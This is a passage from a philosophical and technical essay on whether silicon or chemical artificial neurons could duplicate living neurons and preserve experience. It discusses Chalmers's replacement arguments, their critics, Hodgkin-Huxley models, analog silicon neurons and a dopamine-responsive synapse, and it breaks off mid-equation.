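The dancing qualia argument is meant to show that Robot's experiences would also be the same as yours:

1. Suppose that you see red where your silicon counterpart sees blue.
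2. Replace your brain a tenth at a time. At least one of these steps must make a noticeable difference, because nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps.
3. Build the silicon circuit for that tenth, install it beside the living one, and add a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make your experience jump between red and something noticeably different.
5. But your organization is the same in both positions, so you would not say or judge that anything had changed.
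6. It is very implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change. So the same organization probably produces the same experience.

Chalmers says these are plausibility arguments, not proofs. Searle had suggested another outcome, in which you go blind but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that your horror would have to correspond to some change in your brain, but the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. That seems a good answer to Searle, but it doesn't show that you would notice if your experience changed.

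Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal after the switch, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. Ned Block objects that the replacement arguments beg the question, because identical behaviour wouldn't show that experience had stayed the same.

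### What has to stay the same

Both of Chalmers's arguments require the chips to preserve the brain's organization, but a brain has organization at many grains. At a very coarse grain, it has two parts, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to fix everything a person is able or disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be too. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, he would replace them too. In Pylyshyn's version, the grain depends on what we count as an input or an output.

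Chalmers also says that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle is consistent with the view that only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the right organization. So the arguments can't show that a chip would duplicate a neuron, only what would follow if it matched the neuron closely enough.

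In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that the idea of a perfect functional match in another material makes sense. If a process takes a millisecond longer in a chip, that is a small functional difference, and the question of whether a "perfect" duplicate may have it is badly posed. He argues that such differences will add up as more cells are replaced, so we can't assume that experience stays the same.

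Chalmers replied that brains are noisy. A neuron given the same input twice won't respond identically, so a chip only has to stay within the neuron's normal range. This is right about single spikes, but not about a constant error. Suppose a neuron's spikes vary by about 2 milliseconds either way, and a chip's spikes vary equally but average 1 millisecond later. Nobody could detect the delay from one spike, but the average of 100 spikes is typically off by only 0.2 milliseconds, so the delay would be detectable there. Some connections between neurons strengthen or weaken according to the timing of many spikes, and these might respond to the delay.

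Godfrey-Smith similarly answers that neurons' own activity constantly changes them, so small differences compound. But he accepts that a different material might still reproduce everything important. To find out whether it could, we have to look at what a neuron does.

### One neuron in increasing detail

The coarsest description of a neuron that helps you see a red shirt records only whether it fires in each tenth of a second. Suppose three other cells feed it, with strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and it fires if the strengths of the active cells add up to at least 0.8. It then fires only when the first cell and at least one of the others are active. A few transistors, a computer program or a set of water valves could follow this rule. To work in a living brain, the replacement would also need electrodes to detect incoming spikes and pass on its own.

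A finer description includes *when* the neuron fires. Suppose the next cell fires only if signals from two pathways arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other. Each pathway is ten neurons long, and each replacement chip takes a millisecond longer than a neuron to pass on a signal. After we replace one pathway, its signal arrives 10 milliseconds late and the next cell stops firing. After we replace the other, both signals are equally late and the cell fires again. A half-replaced brain can therefore fail where a fully replaced one works. This matters because Chalmers's arguments depend on partly replaced brains. Ordinary digital or analog electronics is easily fast enough to avoid this problem for one neuron.

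The neuron's voltage also rises and falls between spikes, and this can affect its neighbours. Some neurons have direct electrical connections called gap junctions, like those in the lobster. An analog circuit or a computer with a dynamic clamp can reproduce the current through them. But a single voltage for the whole neuron may not be enough. Cao notes that a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce its own local spike and release chemicals nearby, with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. A replacement would then need a separate circuit for each such branch. Block adds, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, that gap junctions let many kinds of molecule through, which a wire doesn't.

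Ion flows too weak to trigger a spike also contribute to brain waves, the large-scale rhythms that doctors can record from the scalp. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that these rhythms, combined with the signals between individual cells, are central to experience. A chip could fire at all the right times without contributing to these rhythms. To contribute, it would have to drive similar currents through the fluid around it.

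The next level includes neurotransmitters, the chemicals that most neurons use to signal to each other. The replacement must detect them, release the right ones and clear them away afterwards. If the neuron has 1,000 outgoing connections, fires five times a second and releases 2,000 molecules at each connection every time, it releases ten million molecules a second. A device with a fixed supply would need refilling unless it could recycle the molecules, as brain tissue does. An ordinary chip can't do any of this without chemical sensors, reservoirs and some way of releasing tiny doses.

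Chalmers gives his first chip "tiny transducers" for this purpose. But once he has replaced two neighbouring neurons with chips, he removes the transducers between them and uses a digital link. The first chip affects the second as before, but no neurotransmitter passes between them. He treats the neurotransmitter as a signal, which doesn't have to be carried by any particular substance.

The difference would show up if the patient took a drug. Caffeine keeps people alert mainly by blocking the brain's adenosine receptors. Someone whose neurons were all chips with digital links could drink coffee and feel no more awake. That changes what the person is disposed to do, so by Chalmers's own standard the organization would not be the same. He could add a caffeine sensor to the system, but then he would also have to add sensors for alcohol, anaesthetics and every other substance that changes how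 people behave.

The finest level includes the neuron's metabolism and growth, as well as signals that spread beyond its connections. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through cell membranes and affects nearby cells. ATP, which carries energy within cells, also acts as a signal between them, as does the glutamate released by astrocytes, a type of glial cell. According to research Cao cites, astrocytes in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

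A neuron also changes its own sensitivity and grows new connections. Cao counts these internal changes as outputs, because they affect how the cell will respond later. A programmable chip could update a stored list of connection strengths, but it couldn't grow a branch towards a new neighbour. Only another living neuron is known to do all of this, and even that might fail as a replacement. Neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors, because they were exposed to different growth factors from those in a brain.

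### The case that the material matters

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that physically very different creatures could share the same mental states. Cao argues that this is much less likely than it seemed, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. The usual examples of things that can be made from many materials, such as mousetraps, have one simple job. A molecule in the brain may help power a cell and also carry a signal, so a substitute would have to do both.

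For example, being greyish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions, but there may be no set of materials that looks green and can do everything a brain does. Cao's argument is about the whole range of what a brain can do. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about whether other materials could support narrow abilities in restricted conditions.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion in her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). According to Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, she argues that the brain is so varied and changeable that neuroscientists always have to simplify it, so we shouldn't assume that the neat patterns in their models are what the brain is really doing. She also defends the view that only living things have minds. Commentators Zed Adams and Jake Browning find two possible arguments for this view. One is that the brain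 is too messy for a digital system to emulate, and the other is that it is far more energy-efficient than any computer.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, published in 2026, brings the two together. A process is medium independent if we can fully specify it without naming any particular physical material or quantity. She calls what a system does *practically* medium independent if a formal description of it meets two conditions:

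1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description accounts for everything that the system is known to be able to do.

A mechanical calculating device with a metal disc meets both conditions, because a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. She thinks no description of a brain meets them. We can build networks of artificial spiking neurons, but they leave out the chemistry and so lack many of the brain's abilities. A description of every molecular signal might include those abilities, but it would take far too much computation to run.

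She expects this mainly because evolution had to economize. Suppose you signal to a friend with your forearm. If it can only be up or down, each position carries one bit, but if your friend can tell 16 angles apart, each carries four. The second code carries more information with the same arm, but it is harder to transfer to something else, such as a light switch. Chirimuuta argues that brains evolved to use whatever physical properties their cells happened to have, because ignoring them would have been wasteful. She cites an estimate that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, over 100,000 times as much. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, had already used energy requirements to argue against the idea that minds don't depend on what they are made of.

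The argument gives good reason to expect that a brain will be hard to copy in silicon, but it is less clear that a copy must be as energy-efficient as the brain to be a duplicate. A brain runs on about 17 watts and has about 86 billion neurons, so each neuron uses roughly 0.2 billionths of a watt. A chip that used a millionth of a watt would need 5,000 times as much power as the neuron it replaced. This hardly matters for one chip, but 86 billion of them would use 86 kilowatts, and the heat would kill the patient if they were inside the skull. That would be a reason not to build them, but it wouldn't show that any one of them had failed to do its neuron's job, just as an artificial heart still pumps if its battery needs frequent charging.

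### Replies from Piccinini and Drayson

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that the brain's computations and neuronal spikes are medium independent. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, he and Neal Anderson point out that researchers can study neural computation largely without considering the brain's material. Artificial networks can carry out the same computations, or similar enough ones, and help to explain how the brain works. Chirimuuta replies that spikes can't be separated from chemistry, because a spike usually makes the cell release a neurotransmitter. Also, a simplified model's success shows only that it captures some of what the brain does.

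Zoe Drayson, another philosopher, argued in 2025 that objections like this misunderstand the claim. On her view, to compute is to implement a formal system, such as the rules of arithmetic, and a formal system isn't tied to any material. Computation in a brain is therefore as medium independent as computation in a laptop, even though the physical properties of brain tissue affect how it processes information.

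Chirimuuta asks in reply why we should think that the brain implements a formal system at all, since it evolved and, unlike a computer, was not designed to implement one. She also says the claim is empty in practice if the only alternative to a brain would be a data centre the size of Asia.

Drayson may well be right about computation, but that wouldn't settle what a replacement neuron has to do, because a neuron may do more than compute. Piccinini says that a corkscrew can be made of various materials but isn't medium independent, because it has to act on a cork. A replacement neuron surrounded by living cells is like the corkscrew, since it has to act on their receptors with the right molecules. When its neighbours are chips too, it only has to send them a signal that they can use, so its task is more like a calculator's. The first chip in Chalmers's story therefore has a harder task than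 the last, unless the last must also respond to chemicals such as caffeine.

### Block on meat machines

Block (2025) considers whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He distinguishes a computational *role*, meaning what causes what, from its *realizer*, the thing that carries out the role. Gears and transistors can both realize addition. Cao thinks that other materials may be unable to fill the brain's roles. Block raises the further possibility that other materials could fill the computational roles and still not produce consciousness, because consciousness may depend on the realizers.

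In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that the mechanism matters, rather than the material, and that neurons using different ions might do just as well. He speculated that the brain's constant switching between electrical and chemical signals might be important. Godfrey-Smith, responding to earlier versions of this idea, offers a more ordinary reason for the switching. Chemical connections are easy to modify, so a purely electrical nervous system might struggle to learn. Block doesn't claim to have strong evidence, and gave each side a probability of 50%.

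The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that every realizer also has a role at a lower level. An ion channel, for example, helps to realize a spike but also has its own role, which something else might fill. The disagreement is then about which level is crucial, and for what. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, rejects Block's distinction between roles and realizers for a different reason. She argues that the two are too closely bound together in living, conscious beings for us to ask which of them matters.

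### Which powers are relevant

This leaves a dilemma for the same-powers test. If a duplicate must have *all* of a neuron's causal powers, only an exact copy can pass, and the neuron itself may fail tomorrow because it will have changed. If a duplicate needs only the *relevant* powers, we need some way other than the test to find out which those are.

We could start from the phenomenon we want to explain, as Brinz does by choosing a model and as we did by asking about a heart's function. To explain how people tell red from green, we would count a power as relevant if it affects how well they do so. For the experience of red, though, this approach is circular in the same way as Searle's "relevant causal powers".

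Another option is to count a power as relevant if it affects the neuron's neighbours. This includes releasing glutamate and nitric oxide and leaves out the cell's colour. But it includes too much, because a working neuron also slightly warms the cells around it. It may also leave out too much, because if Block is right that the mechanism inside a cell could matter for consciousness, a device could affect its neighbours in all the right ways and still lack something important.

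Experiments can narrow the list. For instance, researchers can block nitric oxide and see whether people or animals get worse at a task. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* describes a useful requirement that a simplified description must be able to predict its own future. We can leave out the chemistry if knowing which neurons are firing now is enough to predict which will fire next, but we have to include glutamate if knowing how much the astrocytes have released improves our predictions.

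A coarse match may sometimes be enough. Chirimuuta mentions a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. However, a single experiment that blocks a signal and finds no effect can mislead, because another signal may compensate, much as different combinations of connections could produce the same rhythm in the simulated lobster circuits.

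We can, in principle, find out by experiment how finely a device must match a neuron to preserve what a person can do or say. Experiments are less useful for finding out what preserves experience. Chalmers says that if somebody installed his switch and flipped it, he would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the two circuits are supposed to have the same effects on the rest of his brain, so he would give the same report whether or not his experience of red had changed.

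## The analog silicon neuron

Chalmers's replacement argument requires a chip that does a neuron's job closely enough. Since 1991, engineers have built chips that copy one part of that job, the changes in a neuron's voltage. To judge how well these chips match a neuron, we need the standard account of where the voltage comes from.

### A nerve cell as an electrical circuit

A nerve cell's membrane is a thin film with salty water on both sides. It insulates well, so charge that enters the cell collects against it, much as it would on a capacitor. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* explains that the insulation isn't perfect, so some of the charge leaks out. It leaks through ion channels, pores that let particular ions cross. The membrane therefore has a conductance, g, which measures how easily charge gets through.

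A neuron keeps more potassium inside than outside and more sodium outside than inside. Each ion tends to drift to where it is scarcer, until the voltage across the membrane is just large enough to hold it back. In the circuit, this voltage, E, acts like a battery in series with that ion's conductance.

If someone injects a current I into the cell, it must either charge the membrane or leak away. With V for the voltage across the membrane and C for its capacitance, this gives the membrane equation:

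C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Without the injected current, this is the equation for the cooling coffee, with E in place of the room's temperature and g/C in place of k. A steady current eventually moves V away from E by I/g. V covers about 63% of that distance in one time constant, C/g, which is typically around 10 milliseconds.

A cell that obeyed only this equation would never fire. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, explained firing in the squid's giant nerve fibre by adding conductances that change with the voltage. In modern notation:

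C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

Here Na is sodium, K is potassium and L is a small leak. The gate variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and set how much of each conductance is open. When m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, 7.5% of the sodium conductance is open; raising m to 0.9 opens 44%. A rise in voltage quickly increases m, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. About a millisecond later h has fallen, which shuts off the sodium, and n has risen, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down, completing the spike.

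Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of n in their equation for potassium conductance because it fitted their measurements well enough. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complexity. They suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only when four charged particles were in the right place, but warned that this was unlikely to be correct. Their equations could therefore describe a spike accurately without settling how the channels worked, and a circuit that obeys the same equations might work quite differently from the membrane.

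### The silicon neuron of 1991

Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas introduced their circuit in *A silicon neuron* (1991). They built it from modules that correspond to the parts of a cell. A capacitor serves as the membrane, and each type of ion channel has a small group of transistors that turns a current on or off as the voltage passes a threshold. Filters delay some of these changes, so the potassium current starts later than the sodium current. Douglas and Mahowald point out in their patent, *Silicon neuron*, that an engineer can assemble a neuron this way from measurements of its parts, without first knowing how the whole cell will respond to an input.

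They compared one version with a neuron from a cat's visual cortex. To imitate this type of cell, they added modules for a calcium current and two more potassium currents. With a steady input, both the cell and the chip adapted by firing more slowly over time. The patent shows the resemblance in pairs of graphs but doesn't quantify it.

The chip's voltage spans 1.5 volts, from 1.5 to 3, which is ten times the cell's range of about 150 millivolts. Hodgkin and Huxley found that 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance by about 2.7, whereas a transistor needs about 40 millivolts to multiply its current by the same factor. Stretching the voltage scale tenfold makes the transistor and the sodium conductance equally sensitive relative to their ranges. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* describes the physics of charges crossing a transistor as similar but not identical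 to that of ions crossing a channel.

Douglas and Mahowald say that the circuit emulates a neuron "directly in its device physics" rather than by modelling a mathematical abstraction. This description fits the membrane, since the chip has a real capacitor that charges, but it fits calcium less well. In the cell, calcium ions build up with each spike and activate a potassium current that slows the firing. In the chip, each spike adds a little charge to a second capacitor, whose voltage represents the calcium concentration. The chip represents neurotransmitter at its synapses in the same way.

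### The silicon neuron of 2019

Alain Nogaret's group in Bath, which also developed the analog pacemaker, wanted to copy individual cells. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) first derived the equations of their circuit. They then injected irregular currents into neurons in slices of rat brain and recorded the voltages. Some neurons came from the hippocampus and others from a region that controls breathing. A program searched for the settings that made the circuit's equations reproduce a little under a second of each recording. The team kept those settings fixed and tested whether the equations predicted how the cell would respond to other currents.

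The predicted voltages agreed 94–97% with the cells' voltages across 60 patterns of current. These predictions came from a computer solving the circuit's equations, not from a chip. The team also tested a simpler chip with three types of channel, and its behavior almost exactly matched its equations. The case for a silicon copy of a rat neuron therefore depends on showing that a chip follows its equations and that the equations reproduce the cell's behavior, and the second step relies on a numerical simulation of the circuit.

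The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes a second, each lasting a millisecond and rising 100 millivolts. A model that predicted the voltage perfectly between spikes but never fired would be wrong 1% of the time. Its typical (root-mean-square) error would be 10 millivolts, or about 7% of the 145-millivolt range the team used, so it would score 93%.

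The team also measured how often the predicted and actual spikes coincided, on a scale where 0 is roughly chance and 100% is perfect. The examples they report scored 29% and 43% for the hippocampal neuron and 71% and 56% for the respiratory one. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the living neurons. A good benchmark would be how well each neuron's spikes coincide across repeated runs. If a cell scored only 75% against itself, 71% would be excellent, but 29% would still be poor.

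In another test, the team estimated the three-channel chip's settings from its voltage alone. Some estimates were within 4% of the true values, but the estimate of the maximum current through the sodium activation gate was nearly double the true value. The equations with these estimates still predicted the chip's voltage very well, so a good match in voltage is weak evidence that the underlying currents match.

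More recent work has focused on making such circuits adjustable and reliable. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) reports measurements from a fabricated chip that can switch between single spikes and bursts. As in living neurons, a stronger input makes the bursts more frequent until they merge into fast, continuous firing. Small differences between transistors are still a problem, and the paper tests its proposed remedy only in computer simulations of a revised design.

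### A cell and a circuit with the same time constant

Here is an illustrative example with round numbers, using only the basic membrane equation:

| | Cell | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 100 picofarads | 1 picofarad |
| Conductance, g | 10 nanosiemens | 100 picosiemens |
| Time constant, C/g | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Injected current, I | 100 picoamps | 10 picoamps |
| Final shift in voltage, I/g | 10 millivolts | 100 millivolts |
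| Shift after 10 milliseconds | 6.3 millivolts | 63 millivolts |
| What carries the charge | ions | electrons |

If we plot the two voltages and label the circuit's axis in steps ten times as large, the curves are identical. Both systems follow the same equation, and each term involves the same kinds of quantity in both (voltage, capacitance, conductance and current), but the values differ. By the end, the cell's membrane has gained about 6 million elementary charges and the circuit's capacitor about 600,000.

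A voltmeter would show the circuit's voltage moving ten times as far as the neuron's, so the difference is physical and not just a change of units, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It only matters if we connect the circuit to something that responds to the actual voltage, such as a living cell, and then an amplifier can correct it.

### Four candidates

Searle's computer made of water pipes suggests comparing the cell to a tank of water. A tank with a cross-section of 100 square centimetres could be joined to a large reservoir by a long thin pipe that carries 10 cubic centimetres a second for every centimetre of difference between their levels. If we pour in 100 cubic centimetres a second, the tank's level settles 10 centimetres higher, with a time constant of 10 seconds. The level obeys the same membrane equation as the cell's voltage, but changes a thousand times more slowly. To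 make it spike, we could add a high reservoir and a low one, and use floats in the tank to open and close their valves at suitable speeds. In Searle's version a man turns the valves by following a program, which would give it the same fault as the students' candles. The floats avoid this because the water moves them.

The table compares this neuron with a computer program, a silicon neuron and a second living neuron of the same type. The verdicts on quantities apply only to V.

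| Test | Numerical simulation | Water pipes | Silicon neuron | Living neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same equations | No | Yes | Yes, at a coarse grain | Yes |
| Same quantity, if that means voltage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same quantity, if that means voltage produced by ions crossing a membrane | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outward power to excite a living neuron | With electrodes | With sensors and electrodes | With electrodes | With a synapse |
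| Inner process, described as charge flowing onto a capacitor through changing conductances | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inner process, described as ions flowing through channels | No | No | No | Yes |

The program fails the same-equations test because only the numbers we read off its memory follow the equations. It may not even work through the neuron's states in order, as the circuit does by charging and discharging. Some variables in these equations change much faster than others, so large networks take a great deal of computing. *A Novel Algorithm to Simulate Conductance-based Neuronal Networks* (2026) addresses this problem partly with a form of waveform relaxation, in which the computer estimates whole stretches of a voltage curve and then keeps correcting them. It can therefore have an estimate of a later voltage before it has finished correcting an earlier one.

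The silicon neuron passes the same-equations test only at a coarse level of description. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations multiply the gates together, and the sodium current also depends on how far the membrane voltage, V, is from sodium's reversal potential, E_Na. The 2019 circuit subtracts one gate's current from the other's, and its equation for the sodium current doesn't contain E_Na. Abu-Hassan and colleagues showed that the circuit can still fit a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage very closely. Its spikes coincided with the neuron's 91% and 97% of the time in two tests.

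The missing term would matter if someone changed the salt water around the cell. Hodgkin and Huxley report that the sodium current reversed when they removed enough sodium from outside the fibre. Nothing in the 2019 equations corresponds to removing sodium. In the 1991 circuit, the sodium current flows between the membrane capacitor and a separate voltage that stands for E_Na, so an experimenter could reverse the current by lowering that voltage. In this respect the older circuit is closer to the cell's inner process, even though there is better evidence that the newer one matches the cell's voltage.

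### Voltage, or voltage produced by ions

The silicon neuron does better than the pipes on the same-quantities test only if the quantity is simply voltage. If the quantity is voltage produced by ions crossing a membrane, the silicon neuron fails the test, as do the pipes and the program.

The plain reading is more natural. A voltmeter measures a voltage whatever produced it, just as a thermometer measures the temperature of coffee whether a kettle or a microwave heated it. The source of the voltage is part of the inner process, and including it in the name of the quantity would merge the test of the quantity with the test of the process. A critic who thinks that ions matter can still argue this, but should present it as a claim about the process.

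Even on this reading, the silicon neuron succeeds only in part. Every term in the basic membrane equation matches in kind, but a cell that obeys only that equation can't fire. The equations for firing add m, h and n, which are proportions in Hodgkin and Huxley's account and voltages in the 2019 circuit. So only the membrane voltage, one of four changing variables, is the same quantity in both. It is also the only match among the eight changing variables in the model of the hippocampal neuron.

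Under the plain reading, a computer with a digital-to-analog converter also qualifies, because its output is a real voltage. Most people would want to exclude it, and to do so we have to look at the inner process. A program sets the converter's voltage, whereas the silicon neuron's voltage rises because charge is flowing onto a capacitor.

### What a silicon neuron can do to its neighbours

What a silicon neuron can affect depends on what it is connected to, even when the chip itself stays the same. Alone on a bench, it affects only its power supply and perhaps an oscilloscope. Wired to another silicon neuron, it can make that neuron fire. Connected through an amplifier and an electrode, it can make a living cell fire, as the electronic neuron did in the lobster.

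A living neuron alone in a dish also excites no other neurons, but it has synapses that release neurotransmitter when it spikes, as *An FPGA-Based Silicon Neuronal Network with Selectable Excitability Silicon Neurons* describes. A silicon neuron needs extra equipment to do anything comparable.

*Ion-tunable antiambipolarity in mixed ion–electron conducting polymers enables biorealistic organic electrochemical neurons* notes that analog silicon neurons respond only to electrical signals, whereas ions and neurotransmitters also change how a living neuron fires. Some newer devices made from other materials do respond to chemicals.

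### Duplicating the biology and duplicating the computation

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* considers the duplication of a brain's biology separately from the duplication of its computation. For the biology, Brinz uses a well-known brain model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman to derive six conditions for duplicating a brain. A silicon neuron can help meet some of them, because it has a capacitance, a potential and a current, and it spikes. But the system must also work by transporting ions, which rules out silicon neurons as duplicates of the biology.

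This condition doesn't come from the model's equations. Izhikevich and Edelman call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes what neurons do without specifying a mechanism. Brinz takes the mechanism from Hodgkin and Huxley's account, on the grounds that the model's neurons are a simplified version of theirs. That is reasonable, since the evidence that ions carry the current is very strong. But a modeller who took "phenomenological" literally could leave the mechanism open, and then there would be no such condition for the silicon neuron to fail.

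For computation, Brinz relaxes the conditions because computation is medium independent. An AND gate, for example, gives a 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Some AND gates represent 1s and 0s with high and low voltages and others with the direction of magnetization, and each kind duplicates the other relative to the model of an AND gate. A system can use any physical property to represent a variable, as long as the property is measurable and changes in step with that variable. The system's parts must also interact in the arrangement that the model describes, so a machine with one tape doesn't duplicate a machine with two, even if they give the same answers.

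Brinz applies this to artificial neural networks, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The best candidates for duplicates are analog chips with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Suppose two inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 volts reach a unit through memristors with conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens. Each delivers 2 microamps, and where the wires meet the currents add up to 4. If the first input doubles, the total rises to 6. (Brinz matches the weight to the memristor's resistance, but its conductance fits better, because doubling the resistance would halve the current.)

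Brinz concludes only that memristor chips could duplicate small networks relative to simple models of neural computation. The silicon neurons of 1991 and 2019 don't rely on memristors, but by the same reasoning they could duplicate whatever computation their own equations describe. Their gate voltages would no longer be a reason to deny that they duplicate it, since a computation can use any measurable property.

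The water pipes would also qualify. Brinz's clearest example of a duplicate is a teaching device made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, in which a lever's movement serves as a unit's activity and a pulley's position serves as a weight. The computational verdict therefore supports silicon neurons, but no more than it supports water pipes or wooden levers.

### Why numbers in memory don't count

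On Brinz's account, a laptop running the same network does not duplicate even the computation, because no voltage or charge in its memory rises and falls with a unit's activity, just as none rose and fell with the calculated position of the weight on the spring.

The order of the stored numbers depends on a coding convention, so no instrument can detect which of two patterns represents the larger number unless its designer has built in the code. For this reason, Brinz is unpersuaded by the objection that a stored number is an emergent property of the memory cells, as temperature is of molecules.

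This reply works for memory cells on their own, but less well for a whole computer. A processor contains circuits that compare two stored numbers and act differently depending on which is larger. The code is built into those circuits, so the order of the patterns makes a physical difference to what the machine does next, whether or not anyone interprets them. The argument also wouldn't exclude every digital machine. An engineer could store 7 by charging seven cells and 8 by charging eight, so that the total charge rises in proportion to the number. With a thousand cells for each variable, this might be accurate enough for many models.

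Brinz's second argument draws on the philosopher Matej Kohár. Even if the stored numbers were measurable, the memory cells for two connected neurons would be in no closer causal contact than the cells for two unconnected ones, because everything goes through the same processor. In a silicon network, by contrast, a wire or a synapse circuit joins the neurons meant to affect each other. This argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how the computer writes its numbers.

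*Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) develops a similar idea without mentioning voltages or ions. A system is "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware keep doing particular parts of its computation, and do so for that system alone. Brains are fairly enbrained, because the same neurons do similar work from day to day. A silicon neuron's capacitor likewise does only one job. An ordinary computer isn't enbrained, since one processor does the work of every simulated neuron in turn and may run other programs in between.

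Shiller suggests that enbrainment may matter to whether a machine has mental states but doesn't claim to have shown that it does. Enbrainment also draws the line in a different place from Brinz's argument about numbers, because a digital chip with a separate small circuit for every neuron could be highly enbrained while storing its numbers in binary code. The float-operated pipes would be enbrained too.

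### Whether "voltage" is a fair choice

Two standards count the silicon neuron, but not the water pipes, as a duplicate. The first requires the same quantity, in this case voltage. The second requires the same inner process, described as charge flowing onto a capacitor through conductances that the voltage controls. Only the second also excludes a computer with a converter. However, it would exclude the silicon neuron too if we described the process more finely, as ions flowing through channels, and it would include the pipes if we described the process more coarsely, as something flowing into a store.

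We have a reason to choose the middle grain that doesn't depend on wanting the answer it gives. Hodgkin and Huxley used electronics to hold the membrane at whatever voltage they chose, and found that the sodium and potassium conductances depended on this voltage and not on the current through the membrane. The channels opened even though an amplifier had set the voltage. This gives us grounds, when explaining why a neuron spikes, for treating the voltage as relevant and its origin as a detail. Physiologists had those grounds almost forty years before anyone built a silicon neuron.

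The reason for excluding the converter also excludes the pan on the controlled hotplate, so it isn't special to neurons either. A silicon neuron can therefore duplicate a neuron's *spiking* if it stays within a margin of error fixed in advance. The 1991 comparison is too informal to show this for any strict margin. The 2019 results suggest that a strict margin is achievable for voltage and, less clearly, for the timing of spikes.

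The same defence fails for other things that neurons do. At most synapses, a spike releases neurotransmitter only because it lets calcium into the cell, and a capacitor whose voltage represents the calcium can't replace it. Choosing voltage as the relevant quantity for that process would mean assuming that chemistry is irrelevant. For a neuron's part in conscious experience, nobody has an experiment like Hodgkin and Huxley's that separates the voltage from the ions and shows which one matters, so choosing either one begs the question.

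## Artificial neurons that work with ions and neurotransmitters

In an analog silicon neuron, electrons carry the current, and voltages represent chemicals such as calcium and neurotransmitters. Some newer devices use real dopamine or moving ions instead. If silicon fails to duplicate a neuron because it has the wrong chemistry, these devices should come closer to duplicating one.

### A synapse that responds to dopamine

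At a dopamine synapse, one cell releases dopamine into the narrow gap between it and a second cell. The molecules attach to receptors on the second cell, which can change the strength of the connection. They then come loose, and the first cell takes most of them back.

In 2020 Scott Keene and colleagues at Stanford, with laboratories in Italy and the Netherlands, built a half-living version. The cells that released the dopamine came from a rat adrenal tumour, so they weren't neurons. They sat on an electrode made of conducting plastic, on average 100 nanometres away from it. A salty liquid connected the electrode to a second strip of the same plastic, whose conductance stood for the strength of the synapse. The device works in four steps:

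1. The experimenters apply 0.3 volts to the electrode for two seconds.
2. Each dopamine molecule that reacts there gives up two electrons and turns into a different molecule.
3. The electrons change the electrode's charge, which makes ions move through the liquid.
4. The ions change the charge in the second strip, which then conducts less well.

Without dopamine, the strip recovers when the voltage returns to zero, but with dopamine the change lasts because the electrons can't go back. Keene says in Stanford University's *Stanford researchers develop artificial synapse that works with living cells* that a permanent change made sense for this reason, but that the team couldn't be sure until they saw it happen.

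After the cells had been on the device for two hours, each pulse lowered the conductance by about 8.4 microsiemens, so fifteen pulses lowered it by roughly a tenth. After four hours, more dopamine had built up, and each pulse had a 40% larger effect. The team also made the cells release dopamine by adding potassium chloride. A strong dose led to a lasting change, unlike a weaker one, so the device was responding to how much dopamine the cells released.

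The device responds to real dopamine, but not in the way a receptor does. A receptor binds dopamine largely because of the molecule's shape and releases it unchanged, while the electrode uses it up. The device also has no receptors for haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors, to act on. The electrode may also react with other molecules that give up electrons easily. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the team was still trying to make the device work better among several kinds of cells and neurotransmitters. Alberto Salleo, one of the team's leaders, called the result a "tiny, tiny very first step" toward a brain-machine interface.

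The device also differs from a synapse in its timing. The brain model that Brinz uses in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* includes this rule for learning:

ds/dt = c × d

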